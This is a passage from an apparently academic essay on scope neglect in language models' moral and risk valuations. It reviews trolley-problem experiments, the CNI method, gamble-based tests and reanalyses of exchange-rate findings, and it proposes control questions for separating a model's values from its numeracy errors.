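Many people who would always save the larger group would still refuse to kill for it. "Deontological Ethics" contrasts the trolley problem with a surgeon who could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. In both cases, one person dies and five are saved, but most people approve of switching the trolley to the track with one worker and condemn the surgeon. A common explanation is that the surgeon uses the patient's body as the means of saving the others, whereas switching the trolley would save the five workers even if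 the other track were empty.

According to Rawling's *Deontology*, some deontologists hold that intentionally killing an innocent person is always wrong, even when it is the only way to prevent many similar killings.

Threshold deontology forbids killing or torturing one innocent person to save two or three others from the same fate, but allows it, and may require it, once the number saved is large enough. Alexander (2000), in *Deontology at the Threshold*, attributes this position to the legal philosopher Michael Moore. Hurd (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, summarises Alexander's main objection, which is that the threshold is arbitrary and has no basis in the theory it rescues. If the threshold is 1,000, killing someone is wrong to save 999 people but permissible to save 1,000.

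The table sets out what each position predicts as N grows.

| Position | Kill one person to save N? | Save one person or N others? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the number of lives matters | Yes, whenever N is above 1 | The N others, whenever N is above 1 |
| Absolute rule against killing | No, at every N | Can favour the N others more as N grows |
| Threshold deontology | No below the threshold, yes above it | Can favour the N others more as N grows |
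| Taurek's view | A larger N adds no reason to kill | A coin toss at every N |
| Scope neglect | Much the same answer at every N | Much the same answer at every N |

Choosing whom to save is therefore the better test for scope neglect, since someone who refuses to kill for any number of people can still care how many are saved. But the two groups should appear in separate prompts, because someone who values the larger group only slightly more would still choose it in a direct comparison. An experimenter could ask how important it is to delay a train for an hour to save 10, 1,000 or 100,000 people, with one prompt for each number. The delay harms nobody seriously, so a rule against killing wouldn't justify giving the same rating each time.

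A rule against harming can't justify the flat answers in the experiments on donations, prizes or company spending, because nobody had to harm anyone in them. Taurek's view doesn't match models' forced choices either, because in the experiments by Mazeika and colleagues utility often rose with the number of lives saved.

A threshold can also be hard to see in averages. If people's thresholds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 10,000, the share who accept a killing rises by 25 percentage points with every tenfold increase in N. The average rises smoothly, although each person's answer changes only once.

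### Experiments with graded numbers

*Trolley Problems Reimagined*, by Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues, describes an experiment in which human participants read about Harry, who can stop a terrorist attack only through a plan that also kills bystanders. They rated their confidence that he should go ahead, from −5 (very confident he should not) to 5 (very confident he should). Most were confident that he shouldn't kill 99 people to save 100. They were about evenly split on killing one to save two, and most were confident that he should kill one to save 100.

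This pattern doesn't fit an absolute rule. It also doesn't fit simply counting lives, since all three plans save more people than they kill. Nelkin and colleagues interpret it as threshold deontology with a much lower threshold than philosophers usually propose. Each participant answered only one version, so the averages can't show whether any individual's answer would have changed sharply at a particular number.

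The ratio of lives saved to lives lost mattered more than the difference. In a second experiment, average answers were nearly identical for killing 1 to save 2, 10 to save 20 and 100 to save 200. Nelkin and colleagues suggest that this is reasonable, because trading 100 lives for 200 is like making 100 separate trades of one life for two. If so, a model should give the same answer when both sides of a dilemma grow a hundredfold. Weber's law also predicts no change in this case, so an experiment meant to detect scope neglect should keep the number killed fixed and increase only the number saved.

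Tests on language models have used few different numbers. In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1, on 27 dilemmas from an online trolley game. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) included the standard trolley problem. The table gives both sets of results. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* varied the numbers more widely than either, and found that most models became more willing to act as the ratio of lives saved to lives lost rose.

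| Source | Lives saved against lives lost | Models' answers | Human votes to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | 5 against 1 | All models pulled the lever | 73% |
| Ding and colleagues | 5 against 4 | All models pulled the lever | 68% |
| *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* | 5 against 1 | Seven pulled the lever, one declined to choose | – |

Ding and colleagues collected 3,780 decisions, one for each combination of model, dilemma and ethical framing. Their results therefore show whether a model chose to act at each count, but not how often it would do so if asked repeatedly. The prompts told the model that it was an ethics expert and had to answer, which may have discouraged refusals.

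All the models pulled the lever to save five people at the cost of the chooser's life savings, but none pulled it when saving one rich man required a $1,000,000 bribe. We can't infer from this how much money they think a life is worth, because the number of people saved changed along with the payment, and a model might object to bribery whatever the amount.

We would expect a model that only counts lives to be willing to kill four people to save five. But many deontologists also allow a bystander to redirect a trolley, so this willingness doesn't show that the models would ignore a rule against using someone's body. "Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models" included a dilemma that does involve using someone's body, the footbridge case, in which pushing a man in front of the trolley would save five people. It concludes that the models gave moral weight to personal force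 and intention as well as to the outcome. A stronger test would keep the footbridge and raise the number saved from five to five million.

None of these experiments does this. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Ethical and Safety Gaps in LLMs*, included dilemmas with more than 1,000 people, but weighed those people against a valuable object rather than a person whom someone would have to kill. They don't report the share of answers for each number of people, but they found that DeepSeek-V3 often saved one scientist instead of two people it was given no information about, and sometimes chose priceless artefacts over human lives. Those choices look more like a response to labels such as "scientist" than like a principle about numbers.

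The reasons models give are some indirect evidence for a threshold. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) analysed the explanations for answers to more than 600 trolley problems. More advanced models appealed more to duties in balanced scenarios and more to outcomes in imbalanced ones. A threshold would produce this pattern, but a model could also choose first and then find a justification that suits the choice.

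### Separating outcomes from rules

In a standard sacrificial dilemma, a model might answer yes because it is sensitive to the outcome, gives little weight to the rule against killing, or tends to favour action. The CNI method, named after consequences, norms and inaction, separates these possibilities by presenting each dilemma in four versions. The versions vary whether a moral rule forbids or requires the action, and whether the action's benefits are larger or smaller than its harms.

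The method assumes that a respondent follows the better outcome with probability C. Otherwise, the respondent follows the rule with probability N (which here stands for norms, not quantity). If neither decides the answer, the respondent does nothing with probability I. A respondent with C = 0.3, N = 0.5 and I = 0.5 would act this often:

| | Rule forbids acting | Rule requires acting |
|---|---|---|
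| Benefits exceed costs | 47.5% | 82.5% |
| Costs exceed benefits | 17.5% | 52.5% |

The 30-point gap between the rows gives C directly. The 35-point gap between the columns, divided by the 70 per cent of cases that outcomes don't decide, gives N = 0.5. From the top-left cell alone, which is the usual trolley-style dilemma, the experimenter couldn't recover any of the three values.

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji et al., 2025) applied this method to GPT-4.1 and five open models, each answering alone or in discussion with copies of itself. In dilemmas about directly harming someone, the models rated the harm as more acceptable after group discussion. Human groups show a similar shift because they become more sensitive to outcomes, but the models shifted because they became less sensitive to rules or showed more equal concern for strangers and friends. A model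 can therefore become more willing to sacrifice someone without giving more weight to the number of people saved.

The standard CNI test has only two levels of outcome, so it shows whether answers change when benefits outweigh harms, but not how they change as the benefits keep growing. Experimenters would need to repeat the top row with 10, 1,000 and a million people saved to find out whether a model's acceptance rises steadily, jumps once or stays flat.

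Other tests suggest that models apply yes-or-no rules more reliably than principles involving proportions. *CORDA* (2026), a benchmark of moral reasoning, found that models almost always avoided direct harm unless the prompt told them to use other principles. When the prompt specified a principle, most models scored 0.87 to 0.99 with yes-or-no rules such as avoiding direct personal harm, but 0.72 to 0.93 with principles such as minimising the proportion of people harmed. An answer that stays the same as the stakes rise can therefore look principled when the model is just worse at applying the principle that involves numbers.

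*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) compared answers to the same dilemmas with and without a description of the consequences. The share of decisions that stayed the same ranged from 73 to 97 per cent across models, and was 84 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This might reflect firm rules, but a model can often guess the consequences from the dilemma itself. The test also didn't vary how many people the consequences affected.

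### A test of consistency

If a model accepts killing one person to save five but refuses to kill one to save 500, it isn't following any of these principles. An absolute rule would forbid both killings, counting lives would allow both, and a threshold low enough to allow the first would also allow the second.

One reversal doesn't show inconsistency, because models' answers vary between runs. If a model accepts half the time at both counts, ten runs at each will show fewer acceptances at the higher count about 41 per cent of the time by chance. With 100 runs at each count, a drop of 20 percentage points or more would occur by chance well under 1 per cent of the time.

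Reversals would not be surprising in small models. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, asked three open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, slightly different questions about the same scenario from a single ethical standpoint. They converted the answers into logical statements and found contradiction rates of up to 78 per cent. Their questions changed the framing but not the number of people, so the figure doesn't show how often a model would reverse its answer as the stakes grow.

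Some apparent reversals could still have a sensible explanation. Nelkin and colleagues note that when people are told an outcome is certain, they often substitute their own, lower estimate of its probability. A model might likewise treat killing a bystander as a plausible way to save five people but a doubtful way to save five million. Experimenters can check for this by asking the model how likely the plan is to work at each number of lives.

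## How to tell a model's values from its trouble with numbers

Suppose a model chooses to save 1,000 people over 10 only three times out of four. It might care little about the additional 990 people, or it might care about everyone equally but have a poor sense of how much larger 1,000 is than 10. Forced choices can produce the same logarithmic curve in both cases, so researchers need other questions to tell them apart.

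### Why the same choices fit both explanations

Take a model whose values really do flatten. Its utility for saving N people is U(N) = a ln N + b, and every outcome has the same spread σ. Under the Thurstonian model, the probability that it chooses N people over M is:

P(N over M) = Φ( (a/σ) × ln(N/M) / √2 )

The intercept b cancels out and only the ratio N/M remains, so this model chooses 20 people over 10 exactly as often as it chooses 2 million over 1 million.

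Now take a model that values every life equally but misreads amounts by a random percentage. It reads N as N × e^ε, where ε follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation s. It picks whichever number looks larger, so it chooses N whenever ln N + ε₁ is greater than ln M + ε₂. The probability of that is:

P(N over M) = Φ( ln(N/M) / (s√2) )

The two formulas are identical when s = σ/a, so a shallow slope in the value curve has the same effect on choices as a large misreading. The close logarithmic fits in Mazeika and colleagues' results therefore show that choices depend on ratios, but not that the model values the thousandth life less than the tenth.

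More choices of this kind don't help. If all the randomness comes from misreading the numbers, the model picks the number that looks larger, whether value rises in proportion to the number, its square root or its logarithm.

But if misreading alone explained why the model saves the 1,000 only three times out of four, s would have to be about ln 100, meaning that the model typically misreads numbers by a factor of 100. The Weber fraction of 0.20 that Cacioli estimated for Llama 3 8B suggests much smaller errors. If 0.20 is the relative difference at which the model is right 75 per cent of the time, s is about 0.19 and a typical misreading is about 20 per cent. Errors that small couldn't produce such a shallow curve.

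That doesn't prove the values flatten, because the randomness may have another source. Most forced-choice experiments mix lives with money, animals or policies. A model may be unsure how these compare, and the fitting program can assign that uncertainty to every outcome, even when two outcomes differ only in number.

### Comparing the slopes of different goods

Comparing the slopes of a model's value curves can partly separate its values from its trouble with numbers. If a model values things in proportion to their number and treats one human life as worth five pandas, it must treat 1,000 lives as worth 5,000 pandas. Random misreading makes its choices less consistent but doesn't move this balancing point, because the model overestimates each amount as often as it underestimates it. Its curves for lives and pandas should therefore have the same slope on a logarithmic scale.

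We would also expect equal slopes if the value of both goods flattened at the same rate, so equal slopes are compatible with either explanation. If the slopes are unequal, the exchange rate changes with the quantity, so the model must value at least one of the goods out of proportion to its quantity, although the slopes alone don't identify which.

Fitted slopes contain errors, so a small difference between them may be due to error alone. If the program that fits them gives every outcome the same spread, noisier choices about pandas could also appear as a shallower slope. Writing the two goods' amounts in different notations could have the same effect.

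### Gambles and extra lives

Choices between gambles can reveal the shape of the curve because they depend on how far apart the model's values are, as well as on their order. Suppose a rescue is equally likely to save 10 people or 1,000. Its sure equivalent is the number of people whose certain rescue the model considers equally good. If value is proportional to the number saved, the sure equivalent is the average of 10 and 1,000, or 505. If value is logarithmic, it is 100, because ln 100 is halfway between ln 10 and ln 1,000.

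| Value of saving N people | Sure equivalent |
|---|---|
| N | 505 |
| N^0.88 | 464 |
| N^0.37 | 241 |
| N^0.1 | 130 |
| ln N | 100 |

An experimenter can find the sure equivalent by offering the gamble against 50 people for certain, then 100, 150 and so on, until the model switches. If the model misreads numbers at random, it will switch less cleanly, but still around 505.

Systematic compression is harder to rule out. A model that reads every N as N^0.37, and values what it reads in proportion, also has a sure equivalent of 241. To detect this, the experimenter has to ask how many times larger 1,000 is than 10, because such a model would answer about 5.5 instead of 100.

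Choices between gambles also depend on attitudes to risk. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone might prefer a certain small sum to a chance of a large one because she dislikes risk, or because she has little use for the large sum. A model could likewise count every life equally and still refuse to gamble with them. A sure equivalent of 505 is therefore easier to interpret than one of 100. An answer of 100 could come from valuing each additional life less, from caution, or from both, while 505 suggests that neither has much effect.

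An answer of 505 may not reflect a model's values, because a capable model can recognise the question as a textbook exercise and just calculate the average. If the model then acts on that answer, how it got there may not matter much in practice. But the answer wouldn't explain how the same model rates a disaster when there is no average to calculate.

A question about extra lives removes risk from the choice. The experimenter asks whether to fund the expansion of a programme that saves 10 people so that it saves 20, or of one that saves 1,000,000 so that it saves 1,000,010. A proportional valuer has no preference, because each expansion saves 10 more people. For a logarithmic valuer, the small programme's expansion is worth a ln 2, or 0.69a, which is about 69,000 times the large one's 0.00001a.

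The prompt should state the gain as "10 more people". If the prompt gives only the totals, a model that misreads numbers by 20 per cent can't detect a difference of 10 between two totals near a million, and its choice will be haphazard.

However, a model whose value curve flattens could still show no preference on this question if it ignores the people each programme already saves and looks only at the 10 extra. The experimenter can follow up by offering a choice between ten rescues of 50 people each and one rescue of 1,000. If the value of a rescue grows as the number of people saved raised to the power of 0.37, the ten small rescues are together worth about 3.3 times as much as the large one, although they save half as many people. A model that chooses the large rescue doesn't have such a curve.

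### The control questions

Questions about gambles and extra lives test how the value a model assigns changes as the amounts grow. Four simpler controls test whether the model can read and use those amounts.

The experimenter should ask the model which amount is larger and by what factor. The amounts and their wording should match the value question, and the comparison should be in a separate chat so that it doesn't influence the ratings. Asking for the factor is a better test than asking only which is larger, because a model with a badly compressed scale can still get the order right. Even a model that gives the correct factor may not use it when rating a disaster.

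A model can also answer wrongly for reasons unrelated to numbers. The base version of Llama 3 8B scored 50 per cent on Cacioli's comparisons because it couldn't follow the instructions, even though its activations encoded the numbers' sizes at least as clearly as the chat version's did. Including a few very easy pairs, such as 3 and 900, helps identify this problem.

A model's answer should stay the same when only the notation or unit changes, as when a prompt writes one million deaths as 1,000,000 or 2 tonnes of grain as 2,000 kilograms. If its rating or budget changes by more than it usually does between runs, the way it processes the number is affecting the answer. A stable answer doesn't fully rule out trouble with numbers, because the model could compress the quantity in the same way in every notation.

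One test is to ask the model to choose between saving 1,000 people and saving the same 1,000 plus 500 others. If saving more people adds any value, however little, the larger rescue is better. Even Taurek's argument against counting lives gives no reason to refuse it, because nobody loses anything when the rescue includes more people. If the model chooses the smaller rescue only when the prompt gives the totals as 1,000 and 1,500, it is probably having trouble with the numbers.

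This control also tests the assumption that the spread is constant. The shallow curve from the opening example implies that the model would choose 1,500 people over 1,000 only about 52 per cent of the time. If it does so every time, the randomness in the fitted curve can't come from misreading the amounts, and probably comes from comparing unlike goods.

**Does the curve change when the amounts appear together?** The worth of saving 1,000 people shouldn't depend on what else is on the list, so a curve that reflects the model's values should keep its shape. A curve that is flat only because the model had nothing to compare the amount with should become steeper, as the money ratings did in joint evaluation. The amounts should lie far outside the rating scale, such as 300 to 3 million deaths on a scale from 0 to 100, so that the model can't copy them as its ratings.

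The table shows what each of the four explanations predicts. Some cells have no firm prediction because an explanation for flat ratings may not imply anything about gambles.

| Question | Absorbed human scope neglect | Flattening value | Trouble with numbers | Stakes should not change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which is larger, and by what factor? | Correct | Correct | Wrong order, or too small a factor | Correct |
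| Same amount in another notation or unit | Little change | No change | Answer may shift | No change |
| The same 1,000 people, or 500 more as well? | The larger rescue | The larger rescue | Mistakes when only totals appear | The larger rescue |
| Amounts alone, then together | Flat alone, steeper together | Same curve | Misreadings remain, but comparison may reduce compression | Flat both times |
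| Even chance of saving 10 or 1,000 | No firm prediction | About 100 if logarithmic | Around 505 if errors are random, lower if compressed | Depends on the rule about risk |
| 10 more people, on top of 10 or a million | Small programme if the cause is numbing | Small programme | Haphazard if only totals appear | Depends on the rule |

### An invented example

This example uses invented answers to show how to use the questions together. Model X rates disasters one at a time on a scale from 0 to 100. It rates 10 deaths at 60 and 10,000 deaths at 72, which gives a magnitude exponent of about 0.03.

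| Question | Model X's invented answer |
|---|---|
| How many times as many is 10,000 as 10? | 1,000, in 49 of 50 runs |
| Rating for "ten thousand" and for 10^4 | 71 and 73 |
| 1,000 people, or 1,500 including the same 1,000? | 1,500, in 50 of 50 runs |
| Ratings for 10 and 10,000 deaths in one list | 5 and 90 |
| Sure equivalent of an even chance of saving 10 or 1,000 | 240 |
| 10 more people, on top of 10 or a million | 26 choices for the small programme, 24 for the large |

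Model X gives the correct factor between the numbers, its ratings barely change with notation, and it always chooses the larger rescue. Serious misreading of the numbers therefore probably doesn't explain its flat ratings.

When both disasters appear in one list, the exponent rises to about 0.42. A budget limit or a moral rule would still apply with another disaster on the list, so the flat ratings given to disasters rated alone probably aren't principled. This result fits inherited scope neglect, but it would also fit a model that could not place a disaster on the scale without a second one for comparison.

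On its own, the sure equivalent of 240 suggests a power curve with an exponent of 0.37. But with that exponent, 10 extra lives would be worth about 1,100 times as much in the small programme as in the large one, and Model X has no clear preference between the two programmes. If it also chooses one rescue of 1,000 people over ten rescues of 50, the best remaining explanation for the 240 is caution about gambling with lives.

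If Model X had chosen the small programme in 49 of 50 runs and its ratings had stayed flat in the list, the obvious explanation would be that the value it places on larger numbers levels off. The experimenter would have to fix the model's trouble with numbers before drawing any conclusion about its values if it had said that 10,000 was about 20 times as many as 10.

### Gambles over larger and larger sums

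Mikaelson and colleagues, who work with the research organisation Rethink Priorities, ran the published test closest to the gamble control, using money instead of lives. They told each model that it was playing a choice game and offered it a gamble with an even chance of paying half or one and a half times its expected value. At an expected value of $10, for example, the gamble paid $5 or $15. The expected values ran from $10 to $10 million. At each level, the model compared the gamble with 41 sure amounts, 50 times each.

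They report the risk premium as the percentage by which the sure equivalent falls below the expected value. Every payoff grows by the same factor, so a power or logarithmic utility curve predicts the same premium at all stakes. Given an even chance of 0.5 or 1.5 times the expected value, a model with logarithmic utility would accept a sure 86.6 per cent of the expected value (the square root of 0.5 × 1.5), whether the gamble was over $10 or $10 million.

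| Model or value rule | Premium at $10 | Premium at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick | Within 4% of zero | Within 4% of zero |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 0% | About 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 | About 5% | About 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | About 10% | About 24% |
| Proportional value | 0% | 0% |
| Power curve, exponent 0.37 | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Logarithmic value | 13.4% | 13.4% |

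The four more capable models became more cautious as the stakes rose, so neither a logarithmic nor a power curve over the prize describes their choices. Sonnet 5 ended up much more cautious than a logarithmic curve predicts. Its premium of 24 per cent is close to the premium for a value of −1/N, which stays below a fixed ceiling however large the prize becomes.

A curve over total wealth would fit GPT-5.6 Sol's choices better. Someone with about $6 million and a logarithmic value for total wealth would be almost risk-neutral about a $10 gamble and require a premium of about 8 per cent at $10 million. The same person's premium would be under 2 per cent at $1 million, so choices at intermediate stakes could test this explanation. Wealth is a much less plausible explanation for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5, because a 5 per cent premium on the $10 gamble would imply that the player's total wealth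 was only about $15.

Trouble with large numbers doesn't explain the caution well either. If it did, we would expect the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to be cautious too, but it stayed close to neutral at every level. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that the more capable models may be reproducing people's greater caution over large sums, or that later training taught them to be more careful when more is at stake.

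Another of their experiments shows that a model's caution can change while the numbers stay the same. The models chose between sure amounts and gambles with an expected value of 10 tokens. The tokens had no stated use. Opus 5 treated a gamble as equal to a sure 9.1 tokens when it decided for itself, 9.5 for another AI and 8.0 for a human. Kimi K3's figure fell from 9.6 for itself to 7.8 for a human. These shifts can't come from misreading the numbers, because the amounts were identical. They may reflect beliefs about human caution, since the models had to estimate what the person or AI would want. GPT-5.6 Sol, Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3 8B showed no meaningful difference.

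A threshold in the scenario can have a similar effect. Mikaelson and colleagues tested realistic stories in which the gamble's lower result would trigger a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank. Some models then chose cautiously, and rewording the story hardly changed their choices. Rewording changed cautious choices much more when the lower result was just a smaller amount of something, such as revenue. A sure equivalent well below the gamble's average can therefore reflect a sensible rule about avoiding disaster, so experimenters who want to measure a value curve should leave such thresholds out.

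### Exponents that gambles cannot identify

Some gambles don't reveal a model's value curve. Marks and Vollberg fitted separate exponents to mixed gambles, in which the model chose between a certain £0 and an even chance of winning G pounds or losing L pounds. The exponents for gains ranged from 0.22 in llama-3.1-70b to 0.97 in claude-sonnet-4.5, and gemini-3-flash's was 0.34. These figures look like evidence that value flattens in some models and not in others.

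But suppose gains and losses have the same exponent α and the same weight, as they nearly did for most of the models. The gamble is then worth taking when G^α > L^α, which for any positive α means G > L. So α doesn't affect which option is better, only how consistently the model chooses it. That consistency depends on the difference between G and L in pounds when α is near 1, and on their ratio when α is near 0.

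An exponent of 0.34 might mean that the model values each additional unit less, or that it values amounts in proportion to their size but tells them apart by their ratio. Gemini-3-flash's other choices support the second reading. If its value curve really had an exponent of 0.34, it would take a sure £2 over an even chance of £12 or nothing. But across all types of gamble, it took 97 per cent of those with the higher expected value.

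### Comparisons, units and larger payoffs

Cacioli's experiments cover the first two control questions but include no question about what an amount is worth. They also cast doubt on the assumption of proportional misreading. Llama got about 11 per cent of pairs wrong when one amount was three times the other. If random misreadings of about 20 per cent were the only cause of its mistakes, it would almost never have got those pairs wrong, so some of its errors must have another source, perhaps the wording of amounts such as "three dozen".

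Changing units caused much more trouble. Llama and Mistral scored between 47 and 50 per cent, no better than guessing, when they compared durations or distances in different units, such as 1 year and 200 days. Cacioli found that the models' activations were less alike for the same amount in two units than for different amounts in one unit. The planned follow-up with a single unit didn't take place, so the models may have failed to convert the units rather than to judge size. An experiment on scope neglect that moved from days to years could easily have the same problem.

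*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tested five models in games where they could cooperate, with all the payoffs multiplied or shrunk. The scaling had no real consequences for anyone, but it changed Grok's cooperation by up to 64 percentage points. The models often moved in opposite directions, and much of the change came when payoffs were at or below their original size. People's behaviour usually changes only modestly even when real stakes rise a great deal, so these results are evidence against the simplest version of the inheritance view.

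These shifts look more like trouble with numbers than like a value curve, since multiplying every payoff by the same factor leaves their ratios unchanged. But they could still reflect the model's values, because a model may treat 100 points as a larger prize than 1 point. A stricter test would keep the prize the same and describe it as either $2 or 200 cents.

Larger numbers can also make choices less coherent. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) measured this with the CCEI, an index that equals 1 when all of a chooser's decisions could come from one stable set of preferences. In choices involving risk, a Qwen model's score fell from 0.932 at ten times the original stakes to 0.899 at a hundred times and 0.802 at a thousand times. Its scores for social choices fell less, from 0.991 to 0.935.

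A flattening value curve can't explain this decline, because a model that followed any fixed rising curve would score 1 at every scale. Misreading or careless arithmetic with longer numbers is a more natural explanation. But the index doesn't measure how steeply choices respond to the stakes, and the result covers only one model family, from 2025 or earlier.

### Amounts alone and together

Presentation affects some models' choices about gambles as well as their ratings. Mikaelson and colleagues had models choose between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and sure amounts of 5 to 15 tokens, with the sure amounts either in one prompt or in separate prompts. The change in format shifted the sure amount that Opus 5 treated as equal to the gamble by about 1.5 tokens, but made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. They suggest that models give stable answers when they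 calculate the gamble's expected value, which is the same in either format.

Extra context can also make choices worse. When each choice had its own prompt, kimi-k2.5 took 94 per cent of the favourable gambles in Marks and Vollberg's money task and 10 per cent of the unfavourable ones. When the prompt also contained its earlier ratings and choices, it took 74 per cent and 26 per cent, although its ratings became more proportional. If one stable value curve produced both the ratings and the choices, the choices should also have moved closer to expected value.

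Marks and Vollberg's joint ratings are also a rough numeracy check. They show that gpt-5-nano and kimi-k2.5 could read the sums, so misreading is unlikely to be why these two models' ratings stayed flat when they rated each sum alone. In an equivalent test with lives, each model would compare 10, 10,000 and 10 million deaths, rate them alone and together, and choose between gambles involving the same numbers.

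## How far the result depends on wording and context

If the same model's response curve is flat under one wording and steep under another that was meant to ask the same thing, the curve depends on the question as well as the model. Wording can affect a logarithmic curve, U(N) = a ln N + b, in three ways:

- It can shift the level b, which raises or lowers the value of a good by the same amount at every quantity.
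- It can change the slope a, which is the response to quantity itself.
- It can add noise, so that some amounts land too high or too low and the model seems to value them erratically.

The table shows each effect on invented utilities for saving lives.

| Effect of a new wording | 1 life | 100 lives | 10,000 lives | 1,000,000 lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (slope 0.3, level 0) | 0 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
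| Level rises by 1 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 5.1 |
| Slope halves | 0 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Noise increases | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

Only the halved slope makes the model less sensitive to scope. The other two can easily look like a change in sensitivity, because exchange rates depend on both the level and the slope, and a noisy curve can look flat between any two points.

### One life or $30

Most of the evidence on wording concerns the forced-choice experiments by Mazeika and colleagues. A commenter in an online discussion of their paper used the released code to rerun some of the experiments on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. In one prompt, GPT-4o-mini had to choose between one person being saved from a terminal illness and receiving $30. When the money was option B, the model chose the money with a probability of 68 per cent. When the order was reversed, it chose the person being saved with a probability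 of 99.999 per cent.

The commenter asked the model to explain why it had chosen the $30. It answered that the money was a tangible benefit and that the question gave too little context about how the rescue would affect the wider world. It didn't mention that the person would die if it took the money. The commenter concluded that the model was choosing which of two pieces of news it would rather hear, not which of two events to bring about. People recover from serious illnesses every day, so one more recovery is less newsworthy than an unexpected $30.

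To test this, the commenter reworded each option to state what would be lost. Taking the $30 meant that the person would die, and saving the person meant receiving $0. GPT-4o-mini then chose to save the person more than 99.9 per cent of the time, whichever option came first.

Rewording the question produced a very large change. If both spreads are 1, the original answers, averaged over both orders, imply that the life has about 0.6 units more utility than the $30. The answers to the reworded question imply a gap of at least 4.4 units. Both wordings offered one life and $30, so the result shows a shift in level but can't show whether the slope changed.

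The model's explanation is weak evidence for the news reading, because when the model chose the life, it defended that choice just as fluently, calling the impact of saving a life "immeasurable". Mazeika, who replied in the discussion, had also noticed that models tend to justify a choice after making it, even when they are indifferent. The effect of the rewording is better evidence, but the new prompt also explicitly mentioned a death, which could have changed the answer even if the model had understood the original question.

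Mazeika could not reproduce the choice of $30 over a life. In his tests, GPT-4o-mini chose the life more than 95 per cent of the time. He also pointed out that nearly all the sums of money ranked below the lives in the full experiment. The commenter had also noticed this, and had used the $30 only to illustrate how a model might read the question.

### Hearing news and causing events

The prompts ask which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer, and Mazeika explained that this wording was deliberate. The model was supposed to evaluate what each piece of news implied about the world, relative to an assumed baseline.

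The commenter replied that the results then don't measure the value of a life in the ordinary sense. For example, it is simply good news if someone in Nigeria recovers from malaria. The same news from the United States also implies that someone caught malaria in a country where it is very rare, which might mean an outbreak. A person could therefore prefer the news from Nigeria without valuing Nigerian lives more.

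Mazeika answered that terminal illness exists everywhere, so news of it does not imply this. He also argued that a choice between saving people from one country and people from another clearly implies that only one group will survive. The commenter found this hard to reconcile with his earlier statement that the options weren't designed to be mutually exclusive, and noted that the released analysis seemed to use prompts without the phrase "who would otherwise die". The discussion ended without settling either point.

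The exchange was about differences between countries, but the same ambiguity could also change the shape of a curve of utility against quantity. The value of news depends on how much it changes expectations. If a model assumes that about 10,000 people will recover from a terminal illness anyway, news that 10 or 1,000 of them have recovered barely changes its expectations, so a flat response to those numbers would be reasonable.

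Presenting recoveries as news could also produce a curve that rises quickly and then flattens. The first recovery from an incurable disease suggests that someone has found a cure, which is most of the good news, and each later recovery adds less. Neither argument applies to someone deciding how many patients to treat. To rule out both, an experimenter can describe specific groups of patients, state that all will die without treatment, and ask which group to treat.

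### Exchange rates under a new wording

The commenter also reran the full exchange-rate experiments on GPT-4o, with and without the sentences stating what would be lost.

| Exchange rate | Original wording | Losses stated |
|---|---|---|
| US lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Atheist lives per Muslim life | 1.6 | 1.3 |

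The rankings stayed the same, but every rate moved closer to 1. The commenter doubted that the data could distinguish a rate of 1.4 from equal treatment.

The rates shouldn't have moved if the model had one fixed set of values and had always read the question as a choice between two rescues. Let V_X and V_Y be the values of saving groups X and Y, and suppose that each group's death is as bad as its rescue is good. In the original wording, the model saves X when V_X > V_Y. In the new wording, it saves X when:

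V_X − V_Y > V_Y − V_X

This simplifies to V_X > V_Y, so the balancing point is the same. The new wording doubles the gap between the options, so its only effect should be to make choices more consistent. The model must therefore have read the original question differently, weighed deaths differently from rescues, or judged the groups differently once the prompt mentioned deaths.

It is harder to tell whether the slope changed. When two groups' curves have the same slope, the logarithm of their exchange rate is the difference in their levels divided by that slope. The rate can therefore approach 1 either because the model favors one group less or because it has become more sensitive to numbers. The second explanation is plausible here because the new wording states each number twice, once for the people saved and once for the same people dying.

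The country results fit a steeper slope surprisingly well. The logarithm of the rate between the United States and Japan fell by a factor of 3.4, and the one between Nigeria and Japan by 3.3. This would happen if the model had become about 3.4 times as sensitive to the number of lives, but also if its preferences between countries had all weakened to the same degree.

The logarithm fell by a factor of more than 5 for Christians and less than 2 for Muslims. A single change in a shared slope can't produce both drops, so unless noise explains the difference, the levels must have changed too. The commenter reported only the rates, but with the slopes we could separate the two effects.

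Mazeika reported that the original results held under other phrasings, and that adding "who would otherwise die" barely changed the size of the utilities. This is compatible with the commenter's results, because stating the losses changes the question more than adding that phrase does. Mazeika agreed that the team should have made clearer whether the options excluded each other, and that spelling this out could change the utilities.

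He also agreed that the models don't have a single utility function. Giving a model a persona changed its values, and letting it reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1. The rates alone don't show whether reasoning weakened the model's preferences between countries or led it to give the numbers more weight.

### How order bias can flatten a curve

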